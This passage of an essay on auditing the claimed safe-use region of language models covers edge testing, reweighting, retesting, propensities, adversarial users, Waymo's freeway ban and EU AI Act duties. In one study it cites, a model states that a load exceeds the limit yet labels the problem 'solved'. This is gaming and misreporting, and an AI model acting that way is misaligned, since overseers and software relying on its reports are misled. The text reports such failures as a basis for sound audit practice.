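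That may be good enough for comparing AI systems. But if a region includes tasks up to level 2, a one-level disagreement between raters can decide whether a task is inside it. The auditor could include a task only if both raters put it at level 2 or below, though the region would then cover fewer tasks.

The grading should be checked too, especially when the limit is 1%, since 2 of the 100 grades checked by hand in the ADeLe study were wrong. Yang and Wang had a model from another family repeat their automatic classification of 94 replies, and it agreed on 83. On a stricter check of the replies that stated a violation, agreement was 32 of 38, or 84%, just below the 85% they had required in advance. Agreement can't reveal a bias that both judges share, as Zhao points out, so people should check some of the grades as well.

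A random sample may contain few invoices of 19 or 20 lines, where the model may be close to its limit, so the auditor should add more. Yang and Wang did something similar with a physical limit, setting loads and speeds from 0.01% to 30% beyond it. In one series of beams, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six loads that were 0.03% too high and all six that were 0.1% too high. It missed larger violations in other sets, so 0.1% is not a dependable threshold. Very close to the limit, the right answer can depend on whether the solver treats the printed numbers as exact or rounded, so the item must specify which.

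Extra items near the edge distort the overall failure rate unless the auditor reweights them to match real use. Suppose half of 600 test invoices come from a band near the edge that contains 5% of real invoices. The model fails six of those 300 (2%) and none of the others. Its raw failure rate is 1%, but its reweighted rate is 5% × 2%, or 0.1%.

### Tracing failures and retesting

Suppose five of those six failures involve a credit note. The auditor can generate pairs of invoices that differ only in whether they include one. If the failures occur mainly on the invoices with credit notes, the developer can exclude such invoices from the region, and the auditor can test the smaller region on new invoices.

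Plausible explanations can fail this kind of test. Yang and Wang suspected that models accept impossible beams because rejecting the whole problem means withholding other answers that are valid. If so, models should reject fewer impossible beams when the problem asks for more of those valid answers. Claude Opus 5 instead rejected 14 of 20 when the problem asked for no other valid answers and 18 of 20 when it asked for three.

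Tracing frequent failures first makes sense. Zhao cites a 1984 study of IBM software in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 such faults would prevent only 0.02 failures a year, while fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A long list of repaired faults is therefore weak evidence that a system has become more reliable.

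Any change to the model version, system prompt, searchable documents, filters or grading method requires a new test. Results can shift even without an announced change. In Yang and Wang's first round, Claude Opus 5 rejected 9 of 18 impossible disks, and nine days later it rejected 13 of 18 in the same format. Chance could explain a difference this small, but they could not rule out a change in how the company was running the model.

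Repeated tests, like tests of many kinds of task, also give a bad system more chances to pass. If a developer submits twelve versions that all fail slightly more often than the limit allows, the chance that at least one passes at 95% confidence is about 46%. The auditor should therefore count earlier attempts and require stronger evidence from later ones.

| Step | What researchers have done |
|---|---|
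| Fix the claim first | Yang and Wang fixed their rules before follow-up experiments; Zhao's claim for a service is only an illustration |
| Draw fresh items | Yang and Wang tested new beams and disks |
| Use a second rater | Prunty and colleagues did this for demand ratings |
| Test near the edge | Yang and Wang did this at a physical limit, which is easier to locate than the edge of a claimed region |
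| Trace failures to features | Several studies have changed one feature at a time, but not as part of an audit |
| Retest after each update | Zhao proposes it |

Nobody appears to have carried out all six steps on a language model's claimed region.

### Failures that no feature records

A region can pass every step and still fail because of something its features leave out. In one of Yang and Wang's problems, a beam collapses at a load factor of 1.701, but the question describes what happens at 2.211, about 30% higher. One requested answer is the bending that remains after the load is removed. No valid answer exists, because the beam could never have carried that load. Claude Opus 5 wrote that the load exceeded the limit but still gave a figure for the remaining bending. It also marked the problem "solved", so software that reads only that label would pass the design on.

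Claude Opus 5 rejected only 1 of 20 impossible beams, even though it solved all 20 possible beams in the main test and calculated the physical limit precisely in all ten separate questions. Calculation errors therefore do not explain the failure. Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected 2 of the impossible beams and Claude Opus 4.8 rejected none. An evaluator who defined the region of safe use by the difficulty of the calculation would have put these problems well inside it.

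Claude Opus 5's judgments depended heavily on the form of the request. When the researchers asked only whether the load or speed was possible, it rejected all 40 of the new impossible designs and no possible ones. When they asked for a full answer with a single label, it accepted 21 of the same 40, although in 10 of those 21 replies it wrote that the load or speed was too high.

Some models did not have this problem. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected all 70 impossible designs in two sets and none of the possible ones. An auditor can add the form of the request to the region's features, but only after someone has noticed that it matters. The study covers only two kinds of problem, so it doesn't show how common such failures are in other work.

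### What a model tends to do

Ability alone also does not predict behaviour when success depends on a system's propensities, or tendencies. More ability normally helps, but a system can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, the February 2026 paper on propensities, illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious system may still take the $10, and a reckless one may gamble on the $500, even if both can do the arithmetic.

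The paper gives each item an "ideal band" of propensity and multiplies two curves of the kind in the Rasch model:

P(success) = A × 1/(1 + exp(−a(propensity − lower limit))) × 1/(1 + exp(−a(upper limit − propensity)))

The parameter A raises the peak to 1, and the parameter a makes the curve steeper for narrow bands. In the gambling example, the band runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With the basic slope set to 1, a system at −1, the middle of the band, always succeeds. A system at 1 succeeds about 54% of the time, and one at 2 succeeds 17%.

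Adding propensity ratings to the 18 ADeLe capability ratings improved predictions only slightly. On six benchmarks, the average AUROC for 12 models rose by 0.019 when the assessor had not trained on the benchmark, and predictions improved for ten of the models. When the assessor had trained on the benchmark, the gain was 0.0015, which could easily be chance. These benchmarks were not designed to depend on propensities, so the ratings could matter more in work where taking risks or admitting ignorance affects the outcome.

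The researchers could also shift most models' propensities with a system prompt, which is a larger problem for an audit because a customer who tells a model to be bold may get different behaviour from what the auditor tested. The auditor should therefore list the system prompts that the claim covers.

### New combinations of demands

Prunty and colleagues warn that a system in use will very probably meet combinations of demands that its tests never included. An auditor might test 20-line invoices and invoices with discounts, but no 20-line invoice with discounts.

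Predicting the result requires an assumption about how abilities combine. Suppose a system is two units above a task's language demand and two units below its planning demand. If strengths fully offset weaknesses, the predicted chance of success is 50%, ignoring a constant that Prunty and colleagues' model adds to every item. If the weaker ability alone determines the result, the chance is 12%. Their model uses a rule in between, which gives 21%. It accurately estimated the abilities of simulated systems, but those systems followed the same rule, so the simulation doesn't show that real systems do.

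After the researchers merged related capabilities into eight, their benchmark also had no items at the top demand level for any of them. Predictions about very demanding work would therefore have to extrapolate beyond the test items.

### Choosing tasks for a pilot

Prunty and colleagues used these ability estimates to compare how well six AI systems from Google and OpenAI suit workplace tasks. They surveyed 410 employees, each of whom picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18. For each activity, the employee imagined building a robot helper and divided 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. A system's suitability for an activity is an average of its abilities, weighted by those points.

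The points measure how important a capability is to a task, but a safe-use region depends on how much of that capability the task demands. Language is important for both sending a delivery notice and drafting a contract, but drafting a contract demands far more language ability. The suitability score is therefore not a probability of success. Prunty and colleagues offer it as a way to choose tasks for a pilot, and compare it to an aptitude assessment that helps shortlist job candidates but doesn't replace their probation period.

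The scores are more useful for choosing a system than for deciding which tasks to give it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, partly because employees gave most activities similar weights. Employees seldom chose object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight), probably because people do it without noticing. Object permanence was the AI systems' weakest ability on average, so the low weights may hide a problem that a pilot would reveal.

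### Different users have different failure rates

A good pilot at one company may not predict results at another. Zhao argues that reliability is specific to a group of users and conditions, because people bring different mixes of tasks and may disagree about what counts as a failure. For example, an awkward tone might not matter to an accounts department but could make a reply unusable for a complaints team.

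Two people may also word the same request differently. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which formatting changes that preserved a prompt's meaning shifted LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. An auditor who words every request the same way could miss most of the failures. Also, 2,000 conversations with 20 customers about 20 recurring problems provide much less evidence than 2,000 unrelated ones.

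Auditing every customer separately would be impractical. A developer could instead publish a failure rate for each kind of task, and customers could weight those rates by their own mix of tasks. This would work only if the test items of each kind resembled the customers' requests of that kind. Zhao proposes methods for studying variation within each kind, but presents them as a research agenda and has not validated them together.

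### Developers and attackers who adapt

An auditor who samples tasks at random assumes that users don't choose tasks to make the system fail, but a hostile user does. If one in 1,000 varied requests produces a failure, someone who tries 1,000 of them has a 63% chance of finding at least one, and may then be able to repeat it at will. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs adversarial testing. A developer could also limit the region to trusted users, but those users' documents may still contain text written by an attacker.

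Developers can also adapt to the test by training the model on items from the same generator. The model may really learn to solve those items, as Qwen3.5-4B did after training on generated arguments, without getting better at customers' work. An auditor could keep some templates private and compare the model's results on the public and private ones. If the model failed 0.2% of items from the public templates and 3% from the private ones, the public result would be a poor guide to new tasks.

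### Operating domains for driverless cars

Regulators already apply a similar idea, the operational design domain, to driverless cars. A map on the California Public Utilities Commission's website shows Waymo's domain in Northern California, including an expansion that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved in November 2025. The domain can also shrink at short notice. The DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules under which driverless cars must leave and stay out of a temporary zone during a public safety incident.

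On 11 November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. According to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026), three of the cars had entered an active construction zone on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were forming a blockade. Waymo said neither incident caused a collision or an injury. It restricted freeway driving in its other markets and continued to operate on surface streets.

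A map of permitted roads does not show where a construction crew will be working tonight. A rule against entering construction zones would help only if a self-driving car could recognise them, and that ability was in doubt. A ban on freeways is cruder, but the car can follow it without recognising anything unusual. Similarly, if a language model's region of safe use excludes invoices with credit notes, something more reliable than the model should detect them.

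The case also shows why a fix needs its own test. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* (2026) reports that the incidents happened after Waymo had put restrictions and corrective actions in place because its cars entered construction zones in May. This time, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return to freeways.

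### What EU law will require

The EU AI Act will require some of the information an auditor needs, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as certain tools for hiring or marking exams. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect, and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. It also requires the instructions to state the accuracy levels and the metrics used (European Commission, *Article 15*).

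These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The current dates on artificialintelligenceact.eu are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I.

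If a provider knows that an unusual CV format causes errors, Article 13 should require it to warn the employers who use its hiring tool. Neither article requires a failure limit for each kind of task, a confidence bound or a figure for coverage. The duty to describe circumstances also covers only known and foreseeable ones, so a provider that has not looked for rare causes of failure may have few to report.
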